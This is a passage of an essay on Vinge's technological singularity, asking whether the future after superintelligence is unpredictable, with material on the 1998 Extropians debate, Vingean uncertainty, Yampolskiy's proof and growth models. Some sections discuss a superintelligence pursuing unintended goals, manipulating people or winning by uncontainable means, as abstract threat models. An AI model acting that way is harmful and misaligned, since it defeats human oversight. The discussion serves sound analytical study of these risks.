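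The entropy also depends on how she divides up the futures. Suppose she gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four futures, and human beings survive in only one of them. Her entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four futures, so she seems to know nothing. If we ask her only whether human beings survive, her probabilities are 0.25 for yes and 0.75 for no. Her entropy is then 0.81 bits out of a possible 1, so she seems to know something, although she has learned nothing new.

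This is a problem for anyone who holds that all futures after the singularity are equally likely. She has to say which division of those futures she means, and any choice commits her to predictions under some of the other divisions. She could hold strict Unpredictability consistently only by refusing to give any odds.

A more serious problem is that Nielsen's test needs a list of possible futures to start from. Damien Sullivan (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, a message to the Extropians email list two months before the main discussion, had already distinguished between failing to predict an outcome and failing to imagine the possibilities. People in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, he wrote, and people in 1898 did no better with 1998. He considered such failures normal, and routine for science-fiction writers. He thought Vinge had a worse worry, that writers would be unable to project anything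 at all. Sullivan disagreed, because he thought we could predict some boundary conditions and imagine a great many possibilities, and might well come close to the truth without knowing it at the time.

A forecaster can allow for futures she hasn't imagined by adding "something nobody has thought of" to her list. Suppose she gives this entry a probability of 0.97 and gives 0.01 to each of three futures she can describe. The entropy is about 0.24 bits, which looks like near certainty, though she can say almost nothing about what will happen. It is low because she has put everything she can't describe into a single entry, which she can't divide further. Entropy therefore measures reasonably well how unsure someone is among futures she can describe, but it doesn't measure the kind of ignorance that the novelists complained about.

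### Whose horizon?

Chislenko pointed out that every prediction is made by an observer who estimates particular quantities a certain time ahead. So the horizon depends on both the question and the forecaster.

He thought that published forecasts of population, weather, sports results and oil prices might be fairly accurate, but that these quantities no longer reflected the progress of civilisation, and that nobody had a good model of the things that did. Most people had never tried to understand how society was changing, and those who had tried had caught only glimpses. "For most people, this Singularity point has already arrived," he wrote. The future would keep looking about as confusing to them, and would just change faster or slower.

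For this reason he preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity". A horizon implies an observer, people can cross it at many different points, and its position is "ever-elusive". He also thought large groups of researchers might come to predict the whole system better than anyone had before, which would put their horizon much further away than other people's.

Chislenko offered no evidence about what most people can foresee, and he was rather quick to conclude that they can't predict the world because they don't understand it. Someone who knows nothing about meteorology can still look up tomorrow's weather. But he was right that it makes little sense to call the future unpredictable without saying for whom. The singularity may already be behind us for an average person, as he said, while the horizon may never arrive if the observers include the superhuman minds themselves. Vinge's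 claim is most interesting when applied to the best-informed people living before the event.

Michael Lorrey, who joined the open discussion in September 1998, concluded that nobody would ever reach the singularity. He argued that as people became more intelligent they would see further ahead, and would always think of themselves as human and of the singularity as still to come. *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Legg, 1998) quotes a reply from a participant called den Otter, who said that the emergence of superintelligence would be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away, and that this was a more useful definition. The two views are compatible, because Lorrey was describing a limit on foresight that recedes as people become more intelligent, while den Otter was describing an event.

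Vinge partly agreed with Lorrey. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 19 September, Vinge accepted that someone who became greater than human would regard the singularity "more properly as a horizon". But he kept the term "singularity", partly because "horizon" suggested the sort of change that people had always been able to get used to, and partly because it implied that the same person would be there before and after. He suggested that we could describe a child as an enhanced four-cell embryo, but the change is so large that "horizon" doesn't seem to fit.

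If he is right, human forecasters may never see past the horizon, because anyone who does will no longer be human. This argument depends on a view about personal identity, and it is weak if the change is gradual enough that people still remember their predictions afterwards.

### Wall or fog

Hanson rejected the image of a wall. He wrote that our vision fades "into a fog of possibilities, as usual", and he saw "no sharp horizon, blocking all view of things beyond". He accepted that new kinds of minds might make the future somewhat harder to predict.

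In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message from July, Hanson (1998) had used the same image to separate two reasons we might fail to see far ahead. One is that it is very hard to work out how all the minds we can conceive of would interact. This produces fog, and he thought we should shine as bright a light into it as we can. The other possible reason is that the creatures that matter most will be ones we cannot conceive of, and will appear before the world has got very far with the ones we can. Analysis would then be futile because it would miss the most important concepts. Hanson didn't believe this, although he admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

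In a fog, a forecaster's uncertainty rises gradually the further ahead she looks, whereas with a wall it stays moderate up to the singularity and then jumps to the maximum. Both can leave us equally ignorant about the distant future.

The two are easy to confuse in practice because nobody knows when the singularity will happen. Say our forecaster would give her usual odds of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for any year before the singularity, and equal odds for all four outcomes for any year after it. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the singularity will have happened by a given year, she has to mix the two sets of odds, and the entropy of her forecast is about 1.48 bits. It rises to 1.83 bits if the chance is 50%, and to 1.99 if it is 90%. Her forecasts for successive years therefore become less certain gradually, as they would with fog, even though she believes in a sharp wall.

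To find out which of the two she believes in, a person should therefore ask herself about a time measured from the event, such as one year after the first superhuman machine, whenever that is. If she still thinks some outcomes are more likely than others, she doesn't believe in a wall.

### From "unknowable" to "less understandable"

Vinge was still making the strong claim shortly before the exchange. In an interview from about 1997, excerpted in More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that the change would be "essentially unknowable", and in a different way from past changes in technology. For example, if we brought Mark Twain forward to 1997, we could explain to him in a day or two how everything worked, and he would probably love it, but a goldfish would remain "permanently clueless" however hard we tried.

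The comparison is about explanation, which is different from prediction. Twain did not foresee 1997, but he could have understood it when he got there. A child with a printed tide table can predict the tides without knowing what causes them. Nielsen similarly wrote that understanding does not necessarily imply predictability.

In his replies to the commenters, Vinge retreated to a claim about explanation, that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He also suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no greater than a human intellect, with a far more capable unconscious giving it extraordinarily good intuitions, and he called this situation "fairly imaginable".

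Vinge even attached a short essay from 1996 describing what the post-human world might be like. In it, billions of connected minds merge to work on very hard problems and then break up again, sometimes into minds of about human size. They compete somewhat as bacteria do, by sharing what they have learned, so the losers keep taking part. Vinge introduced this, with a smiley, as one "possible flavor of unknowability". The essay is speculation, and he gave no odds on it, but it shows that a person can still imagine possibilities for such a world.

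On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though for some reason Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson found the new description "hard to object much to" and thought the real disagreement was now about timing. He thought most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very difficult to imagine if they survived and kept improving their technology for another billion years. He wanted to hear an argument for Vinge's suggestion that this would probably happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and that those machines were only decades away.

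When Vinge restated his two points on 16 September, he added that they left the form of the post-human environment "not at all specified or restricted!" Hanson gave up later that day, complaining that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast everything would change, but did not count them as part of his concept and was unwilling to defend them.

The milder claim could still be false, and the story about Twain suggests a test. Suppose that people in the post-human world bring a bright visitor forward from our time and spend a few days explaining their world to her. Vinge's milder claim is false if she follows their explanations as well as Twain would have followed ours, and true if some of the most important facts make no sense to her however patiently they explain them.

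But the milder claim is of very little use to a forecaster. She can't learn from it which parts of the future will be hard to understand, or whether those parts will also be hard to predict. She could accept it and still be almost certain about all four of her futures, or have no idea which to expect.

The stronger word, "unknowable", still appears in Brand's *Vernor Vinge*, which summarises a talk by Vinge about what might happen without a singularity. According to Brand, Vinge began by saying that he still thought a singularity in the next few decades was the most likely outcome, and that what lay beyond it was "unknowable".

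## Does a mind smarter than ours make the future unpredictable?

Vinge had no proof that the world after the singularity would be unknowable, but others have tried to derive something close to that from the definition of a superintelligence. They reason that if we could foresee everything such a mind would do, we would be as clever as it is, which the definition rules out. Eugene Leitl, a contributor to the Extropians list, gave an early version of this argument in July 1998, in a message that Sullivan quotes. He doubted that he could understand a superintelligence, or "SI", to any meaningful extent. If he could, he wrote, "it wouldn't be an SI, or I would be its peer".

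### The event horizon thesis

This idea is now called the event horizon thesis. In *Event Horizon Thesis*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, steven0461 describes it as the thesis that superintelligence, unlike every other technological advance, will have alien and unpredictable results. The entry takes the idea from *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007) by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the thirteen people who commented on Vinge in 1998.

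Yudkowsky separated two claims about the future once technology improves on human intelligence. The core claim is that it will be far weirder than most science fiction, and the strong claim is that it will be "absolutely unpredictable". His example for the strong claim was Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. On this argument, only someone who played chess as well as Deep Blue could know where it would move, and only someone as intelligent as a superhuman mind could know what that mind would do.

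He was describing a view that he attributed to Vinge, and by 2007 he did not hold the strong version. He had been closer to it in September 1998, when he wrote a message that put unknowability first among the features of his conception of the singularity.

Written out step by step, the argument for the strong claim goes like this:

1. To predict every choice that a mind makes, a forecaster must be at least as capable as that mind.
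2. A superintelligence is more capable than any human being.
3. So no human being can predict every choice that a superintelligence makes.
4. The choices of superintelligences will shape the future after the singularity.
5. So no human being can predict anything about that future.

Chess supports the opening premise. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's moves could beat grandmasters by playing those moves. According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work to which Yudkowsky contributed, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves in order to make it play better than they could.

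The premise holds only for perfect prediction. If Deep Blue's king is in check and only one legal move gets it out, a beginner can predict the move. The premise also assumes the forecaster has no help. Someone with a second copy of the program and a faster computer could predict each move without knowing anything about chess. We could save the premise by counting the computer as part of the forecaster. In any case, people living before the first superintelligence won't have a copy of it to run.

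The argument goes wrong in its last step. A forecaster who can't predict every choice may still predict many of them, and may also predict their combined result.

### Knowing the result but not the moves

Deep Blue's programmers couldn't have predicted its 20th move, but they knew that it would try to win. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky made the same point about Kasparov. We can predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because we know his goal and expect him to be good enough to achieve it. Yudkowsky also imagined a local friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He couldn't predict any of the turns, but he could be fairly sure that they would get there.

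Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player who leads her opponent by D rating points can expect to score, per game,

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If the lead is 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The last column of the table uses entropy to measure how unsure we should be about who will win a single game, treating the expected score as the probability of winning and ignoring draws.

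| Rating lead | Expected score | Uncertainty about the winner, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

When a game-playing machine improves, its moves can become harder to predict while the winner becomes easier to predict. Suppose a spectator watches a machine that is exactly as good as its opponent, and she understands its play well enough to narrow each move down to two equally likely candidates. She has 1 bit of uncertainty about each move, or 40 bits over 40 moves, and 1 bit about the winner. The programmers then improve the machine until it is rated 800 points above the same opponent, and she can no longer tell its good moves from its bad ones. If it has 20 legal moves each turn and she gives them equal odds, her uncertainty rises to about 4.3 bits per move, or 173 bits over 40 moves, but her uncertainty about the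 winner falls to 0.08 bits.

A rating summarizes past results, so the formula can't be used before a player has played, and nobody will have a rating for the first superintelligence. The table also shows that certainty depends on a large lead, and a clever player can have a small one. *Chess and Informatics*, a talk on computer chess, gives the score of the 1997 match as 3.5 to 2.5. We would expect roughly that score from a lead of 58 points, so Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov was hard to forecast with confidence. Similarly, if two equally capable superintelligences had opposed goals, we could know both goals and still have no idea which would prevail.

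The Arbital entry uses a thought experiment to explain how someone can know more about the result of a chess game than about its moves. A woman playing against Deep Blue writes down odds for its next move on every turn. Another opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to her odds, so if she gives a knight move a 5% chance, RandomBlue plays it 5% of the time. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and has a much better chance against RandomBlue.

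She also reacts differently to surprises. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought unlikely, she concludes that she has probably missed something, and she expects to do worse than before. If RandomBlue makes the same move, she concludes that it made a bad move by chance, and she expects to win sooner.

If someone predicting Deep Blue's chess moves could work out every line of play to the end, her odds on the moves would determine her odds on the result. She can't, so knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, gives her information that her odds on single moves leave out. The event horizon thesis doesn't account for this kind of knowledge. Arbital calls her state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", in which we become less confident about an agent's exact actions and more confident about their final outcome. The entry explicitly rejects the claim that we can know nothing about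 beings smarter than ourselves.

Vinge had once come near this idea. In his 1998 reply to Nielsen, he recalled having suggested that after the singularity, people might be able to attain any goal that a human could state and whose success they could measure objectively. This is a forecast of what people could achieve that doesn't specify how they would do it. He accepted that Nielsen had found some clear goals that nobody could attain, such as those that physics forbids.

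### A proof about smarter agents

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tries to formalize the Deep Blue argument as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so he concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" its specific actions, even if they know its ultimate goals.

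At most, this establishes the third step of the argument for the event horizon thesis, that we cannot predict every choice. The paper's later journal title, listed in the references of *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), limits the claim to the impossibility of accurately predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". That claim would hold even if a forecaster were wrong about only one action in a million. Yampolskiy himself says that forecasts can do better than chance, and that we may learn to predict an overall outcome "with some statistical certainty" without being able to predict all the steps.

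The proof also works for any gap in intelligence, however small, such as the gap between a chess player and a slightly stronger opponent. And most of us can't predict every action of a housefly, even though it is less intelligent than we are. If this is what "unpredictable" means, the future was already unpredictable and superintelligence would not make it so.

The argument establishes a horizon only if someone can show that our forecasts become much worse as the gap in intelligence widens. Yampolskiy suggests that the amount of surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. He measures surprise by how far the predictor has to revise her beliefs after seeing what the agent does. But he offers the proportion as a "simple heuristic" and doesn't derive it. It can't hold everywhere, because, as Arbital points out, superhuman play is impossible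 in a very simple and closed game whose best moves we already know. In noughts and crosses, for example, no opponent can beat a careful player, however intelligent the opponent is.

Yampolskiy also appeals to general limits on computation, such as Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. This limit applies to programs whether or not they are intelligent, so it doesn't explain why superintelligence in particular would be unpredictable. We can also still prove things about particular programs, such as that a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will print "hello".

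Another limit is computational irreducibility, the idea that the quickest way to find out what some processes will do is to run them. But Yampolskiy reports that the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible processes they could predict at a coarser level. They worked with cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to fixed rules, and built simpler automata that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals without the small details.

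The paper's practical conclusion is that AI can never be 100% safe, but that people can make it safer, "because we are able to make some predictions about AIs we design". It quotes a suggestion by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that we might predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, and choose among consequences by choosing among designs. Deep Blue's programmers predicted that it would play to win because they understood how it searched for good moves. Nobody has a general way to make such predictions for much more capable systems. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* includes this problem in its research agenda as "Vingean reflection".

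### Where the comparison with chess stops

We know what a chess program is trying to do, but a superintelligence might have the values of its makers, as Bostrom's track hypothesis supposed, or a goal that nobody intended. We can't work out where a friend is driving from the fact that he drives well. If anything, his skill makes his destination harder to predict, since a good driver can reach more places than a bad one.

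We may still know something about an agent whose goal we don't know. Arbital's example is a giant alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the pipes are metal so that they keep their shape, and that the cables carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity is for. Agents with very different goals can find the same means useful, a tendency that AI researchers call instrumental convergence. We can therefore forecast that a superintelligence will probably seek energy, but not what the world will look like once it has used that energy.

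Knowing a smarter mind's goal would let us predict only part of what we care about. In chess, only the result matters once the game is over. But a passenger being driven to the airport also cares whether the driver hits a cyclist, and she can't infer this from the fact that he is trying to catch her plane. More generally, Yampolskiy says that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that the great majority of them are unsafe. People who ask about the world after the singularity often want to know about such side effects, and forecasts that superintelligence would end humanity are partly forecasts about them.

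Yudkowsky (2015) uses the term *cognitive uncontainability* for situations in which we can't hold all of an agent's possible strategies in our minds. A novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but he knows that it won't overturn the board. With a superintelligence acting in the world, we would be as limited as the novice and wouldn't know what limits applied to its actions. Another Arbital entry, which Yampolskiy quotes, describes the strongest case as an agent that wins by means we couldn't have invented and wouldn't understand even if we glimpsed them beforehand. According to that entry, people of the tenth century couldn't have cognitively contained those of the twentieth, although both were human.

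How much a smarter mind limits our predictions depends on how well we understand the field. Chemists know enough to be confident that no mixture of ordinary reagents will turn lead into gold, even if a smarter mind chooses the mixture. Nobody understands human psychology nearly as well, and people keep discovering surprising ways to manipulate one another, so we should expect a smarter mind to find more.

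We can sometimes forecast a result even when we haven't thought of the strategies that will produce it. If a superintelligence has a known goal and people are the only obstacle, every method they have overlooked makes its success more likely. But such strategies can also produce kinds of results that nobody had considered. A tenth-century merchant who knew that his descendants would want news of distant relatives, and would become very good at getting what they wanted, could have predicted that the news would travel faster. He would probably have imagined better horses, and he could hardly have predicted that people would pay to spend time away from their telephones.

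Yudkowsky doesn't claim that his reply makes the future easy to predict. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* (2008), he says he tries to ask whether a possibility is allowed or prohibited rather than what will happen, and that we shouldn't seem to be getting strong information about most aspects of the future. Leitl went further in his argument with Hanson in July 1998. He thought it dangerous to assume that we can make useful forecasts across decades of dramatic growth, because this gives people the illusion that they can plan sensibly. Anyone who reasons from chess to history risks this illusion, since she may feel as sure of the superintelligence's goal as she is of Deep Blue's.

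### Goldfish, ants and human understanding

In 1998, Vinge and his critics argued less about predicting moves and results than about comprehension. If Vinge's comparison of humans to goldfish is right, it would undermine the reply from chess. A goldfish in a car can't predict which way the driver will turn, and it also can't understand that the driver is going to an airport, because it has no idea what an airport is. If superintelligences are as far beyond us, we can't count on knowing their goals, because we might not understand those goals even if somebody told us what they were.

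Hanson replied that the comparison treats intelligence as a scale on which each creature finds anything much higher incomprehensible. He thought understanding depends instead on whether a creature can grasp abstract ideas at all. Goldfish apparently can't, which is why they don't understand us. Our ancestors crossed a threshold when they acquired general language, and Hanson pointed out that theories of language, logic and computation also distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a very wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Since humans have crossed that threshold, they should be able to understand a good deal about minds more capable than their own.

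He conceded that the best account of the most competitive new minds may need concepts nobody has developed yet. But he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop those concepts, or follow them if somebody explained them. He added that groups already understand things none of their members do.

The threshold is plausible, but we know of only one species that has crossed it. We can't tell whether there is another above us, just as an animal without language couldn't have foreseen language. Hanson's argument gives us a reason to try to understand minds smarter than ours, but it doesn't guarantee that we will succeed.

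Sullivan thought the theory of computation gave something like a guarantee that we could understand a superintelligence. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that a single simple machine, the universal Turing machine, can carry out any calculation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. A person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps, so if a superintelligence is a computer program, they can in principle work through everything it does. As Sullivan put it, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer". He found it slightly incoherent to use Turing's theory to argue that machines could think and then assume that they would become intrinsically impossible for us to understand, although he wasn't sure he could prove the inconsistency.

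In his comment on Vinge, he compared the gap between us and a superintelligence to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He thought a difference in kind would be more like the one between a wristwatch and any computer, and he saw no evidence that a mind smarter than ours would differ from us in that way.

This argument supports the claim that we could understand a smarter mind more strongly than the claim that we could predict one. A fast computer can carry out a billion steps in a second, but a person following one step per second without sleeping would need about 32 years. Sullivan recognized this difficulty and compared our detailed understanding to an old processor's attempts to break codes that a much newer one changes every day. The understanding might be out of date when it came, "but it would still be understanding". A forecaster, however,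 cannot use an answer that arrives after the event. It is also doubtful whether following the steps amounts to understanding them, since a clerk could carry out every instruction in a chess program by hand without noticing that he was playing chess.

Hal Finney, who joined the open discussion on the Extropians list, took the opposite approach and accepted a comparison even less flattering than Vinge's. In the selection by Finney and colleagues, he supposes that posthumans will be to us as we are to insects. Insects probably don't understand anything, he says, but evolution has given them a model of the world that is good enough for their purposes. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, including people, and since some people do try to catch butterflies, this counts as a successful prediction. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have long thrived alongside us without understanding what we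 are doing. Finney concludes that we might similarly predict some simple things about posthumans, at a level we can understand.

The example refutes the claim that a much simpler creature can predict nothing about a more complex one. But the insects that live with us today are the ones whose models worked. A butterfly that can avoid a net may still lose its meadow to a car park, which it could not have foreseen by instinct. Natural selection also had many generations to correct insects' mistakes about large animals, whereas people who meet the first superintelligence won't have had any generations of such correction.

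Partly as a concession to Hanson, Vinge described a mind with an ordinary top level and an extraordinary unconscious. He borrowed the idea from Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind*, in which a mind consists of many simpler agents, and it also gives him an answer to his critics. We could talk to the agent at the top and understand what it told us. If we asked why it had chosen one plan over another, it might honestly reply that the plan felt right, but the actual reasons would be spread across far more processing than any person could examine. Understanding such a mind in general, as Hanson expected us to, would not be enough to predict its choices.

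Sullivan answered that such minds already exist. In a message of 13 September 1998, he compared Vinge's creature to a company, whose chief executive has an ordinary human consciousness but makes decisions based on "superhuman levels of prior processing" by other people. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747. The comparison has limits, because a company is made up of people who want familiar things and can explain their own part of the work to one another. But an outsider who couldn't explain how a 747 flies could still have predicted with some confidence, when Boeing was making them, that the company would try to sell the next one for more than it cost to build.

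## What is a discontinuity, and can one be predicted?

Whether the arrival of a superintelligence would be a discontinuity is a question about the world, not about how well we can predict it. People who agree that it would be one may still mean different things by the word. In a list of questions for a philosophy conference in Munich, Eden (2010) asked whether the singularity is a discontinuity like a phase transition, such as water freezing, or a process like a "wave". The futurist Alvin Toffler used that image to describe how farming and then industry spread around the world.

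At least five things go by the name of discontinuity:

- a jump, in which a quantity goes from one value to another without passing through the values in between
- a change of growth rate, in which the quantity doesn't jump but starts to grow faster or slower
- a finite-time singularity, which is a finite date at which a growth formula gives an infinite value
- a change of regime, in which different rules or a different kind of organisation take over, as when water turns to ice
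- a trend discontinuity, which is a jump measured against the extrapolation of a past trend

Only the definition of a trend discontinuity refers to what people expected. The others describe what happens to a quantity, a formula or a system, whether or not anyone predicted it.

### Breaks on a timetable

At five in the morning on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. The share of traffic on the right went from almost none to almost all within minutes, which is close to a discontinuity. Parliament had voted for the change in 1963, so people knew in advance when it would come and which side of the road to use afterwards, though they couldn't be sure how many accidents there would be.

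An observer can be certain of the new regime without knowing when it will begin. Anyone who lives by a northern lake knows that a cold enough winter will freeze its surface, but not on which night. Very pure water can stay liquid well below its freezing point until something disturbs it, and then it freezes almost at once.

We know much less about changes of regime in societies, because we have fewer cases and no theory as good as the physics of ice. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses "metasystem transitions", in which separate units come under a higher level of control, as single cells did when they formed animals. He thinks it worth finding out whether such transitions are convergent, meaning that similar circumstances produce similar forms of organisation. If they are, we could learn something about the next transition from earlier ones; otherwise,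 we could see a transition coming without knowing what it would lead to.

A process can also be unpredictable without any break. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simple model of a fluid heated from below:

x' = 10(y − x)

y' = x(28 − z) − y

z' = xy − (8/3)z

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, and likewise for y' and z'. The equations contain no randomness, and all three variables change smoothly, without jumps or corners. But if two copies of the system start from almost the same state, the gap between them grows on average about as fast as e^(0.9t). An initial error of one millionth reaches the order of one when e^(0.9t) is a million, which takes about 15 units of time, and the forecast is worthless soon afterwards. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately delays this by less than 8 units.

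The forecaster's horizon in the Lorenz system stays about 15 units ahead of her however long she watches. Nothing special happens to the system when she reaches a time that was once on the horizon, so the horizon isn't an event. Economies may have horizons of this kind too. Sandberg describes Hamacher's model of a market in which price and quantity keep adjusting to each other. For some forms of supply and demand, small uncertainties about the market grow exponentially until nobody can predict it, even without superhuman traders.

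So neither discontinuity nor unpredictability implies the other. A defender of Vinge could fairly reply that Sweden's change was small, and that the people who planned it were still in charge the next day. The arrival of superhuman minds might make the future both discontinuous and hard to predict. But then the unpredictability would come from the minds, and would need a separate argument. The break by itself only rules out forecasting by assuming that things will go on as before.

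### The population that was going to be infinite

A finite-time singularity seems even easier to foresee than the change in Sweden, since its date is part of the formula. If a quantity x grows in proportion to its own size, so that x' = rx, it doubles again and again in the same length of time and is finite at every date. Suppose instead that it grows in proportion to its square:

x' = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² gives x'/x² = k. The left-hand side is the rate at which −1/x rises, so 1/x falls by k in every unit of time and must reach zero at some date T. At any time t before that, 1/x equals k(T − t), and so

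x = 1/(k(T − t))

The graph is a hyperbola, and x doubles each time half of the time remaining before T passes. If T is 100 years away, x doubles in the next 50 years, again in the following 25, and again in the 12.5 after that. An unlimited number of doublings fits into the 100 years, and the formula has no finite value at T.

Sandberg notes that under growth of the form x' = gx^φ, x becomes infinite at a finite date whenever φ is greater than 1, not only when φ is 2. But the date depends heavily on φ. If x starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, it becomes infinite after 50 years when φ is 2, after 500 years when φ is 1.1, after 5,000 years when φ is 1.01, and never when φ is exactly 1. Nobody could use a few decades of imperfect data to tell the last three cases apart.

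For a long time human population seemed to follow the simple hyperbola. Sandberg describes an explanation by the economist Michael Kremer. If people live at subsistence level, better technology supports a larger population, and if more people have more ideas, a larger population improves technology faster. Together these assumptions make population grow at a rate proportional to its square.

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster, with his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, had fitted nearly the same curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who can communicate are able to band together against nature, so that a larger population lives better and grows faster. Their formula for the population N in year t was

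N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The fit puts the infinite value at Friday, 13 November 2026, five weeks away as of early October 2026. The exact day was partly a joke, since the fit had a margin of five and a half years either way and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, according to a biographical note in von Foerster (2003), *Understanding Understanding*.

The formula did well for longer than one might expect. The table compares it with United Nations estimates, rounded.

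| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was ahead of the curve even in 1994, about halfway between the date of the forecast and the doomsday it predicted. But Sandberg says that population has not fitted the hyperbola since 1970.

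These statements are compatible, because population started above the curve and took decades to fall below it. The growth rate shows the failure much earlier. According to the formula, the rate should have risen from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1.5% by 1994 and 1% by 2020. Anyone who checked only the population would have gone on thinking the formula worked for some 25 years after the process it described had stopped.

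A careful reader in 1960 could have safely predicted only one thing from the formula, that it would fail by about 2026, because the number of people can't be infinite. It failed more than fifty years before that. The formula couldn't be used to predict what would happen instead. A year past T, the simple hyperbola gives a population of minus 179 billion. Famine, war, a slow levelling off or a deliberate limit on births would each have prevented an infinite population. Von Foerster and his colleagues expected technology to keep feeding everyone, so that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" if nothing changed. They called for some mechanism to hold families to just over two children. In most countries, parents had smaller families without such a mechanism, as more of their children survived and fewer parents had to rely on their children in old age.

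The astrophysicist Piet Hut thinks this is all anyone can learn from such points. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), he writes that a formula which ends up dividing by zero is certain to be replaced by different laws, but doesn't show what those laws will be. His example is the early model of the atom as a tiny solar system. Physicists calculated that the electrons would lose energy and fall to an infinitely short distance from the nucleus in far less than a second. They concluded that the model was wrong, and took a few decades to replace it with quantum theory. Atoms themselves did not change during that time, so a singularity in a formula need not correspond to a discontinuity in the world.

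Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Sandberg quotes, agree that singularities are mathematical idealisations, but say that these "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime", which they compare to a phase transition and expect to be abrupt. They fitted curves with such singularities to population, economic output and financial data, and concluded that the present era will come to an irreversible end. They think further inventions of the usual kind would not prevent this, because inventions feed the growth that leads to the singularity.

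Sandberg more cautiously takes a singularity in a growth model as a likely sign either that growth will move into a different domain or that factors missing from the model will start to matter. The history of population fits his reading better than Johansen and Sornette's. There was a real change of regime in how many children people had, but the population growth rate took about half a century to halve.

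Sandberg also reviews a model of city growth that shows how little a modeller may be able to predict about what follows a discontinuity. As a city grows, its wealth and invention increase faster than its population, so the equation leads to an infinite size at a finite date. The researchers who proposed the model think resources would run short before then and the city would start to collapse, unless an innovation let growth begin again. Each innovation has to arrive sooner than the last. The model gives a time by which something must happen, but whether the city collapses or starts growing again depends on what its people invent.

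### Changes of pace

In Robin Hanson's proposed history of the world economy, the important breaks are changes in growth rate. According to Sandberg, Hanson found that a sequence of three exponential modes fits estimates of world output over the last two million years better than a hyperbola does. In the hunting era the economy doubled every 224,000 years, in the farming era every 909 years, and in the industrial era every 6.3 years. Growth was roughly steady within each mode, and each change of mode took less time than one doubling in the previous mode.

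A farmer who knew only the growth rate of his own era could not have used it to predict industry, but someone who knows how much growth sped up with both farming and industry can at least guess at a third change. Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and about 140 times faster with industry. If a third change were of similar size, the economy would double every one and a half to two and a half weeks. Hanson also suggested that each mode of growth might last for a similar number of doublings, which would put the next change in the 21st century.

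This is a forecast of a discontinuity based on a regular pattern in earlier ones, so it would be odd to call the break unpredictable if it came. But the pattern consists of only two changes, and the figures for world output in the hunting era are necessarily very rough. Sandberg warns that people can easily choose data points that fit what they expect. He mentions Gerald Hawkins's equation for the dates of humanity's great "mindsteps", in which the gaps shrink so quickly that the dates converge on 2053. The equation is based on only five data points.

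Even if Hanson is right, he has predicted only a rate of economic growth. A person told in 1700 that the economy would soon be doubling every decade or so would have learned nothing about railways or trade unions.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the singularity in a 2005 book, denies that there will be a break in the mathematical sense. He expects growth rates to become extraordinarily large but remain finite, and thinks the future looks like a rupture in human progress because our present understanding is limited. In an exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil said he found it hard to justify a power greater than 1 in the growth equation for knowledge. He preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Double exponential growth is faster than ordinary exponential growth but still gives a finite value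 at every date.

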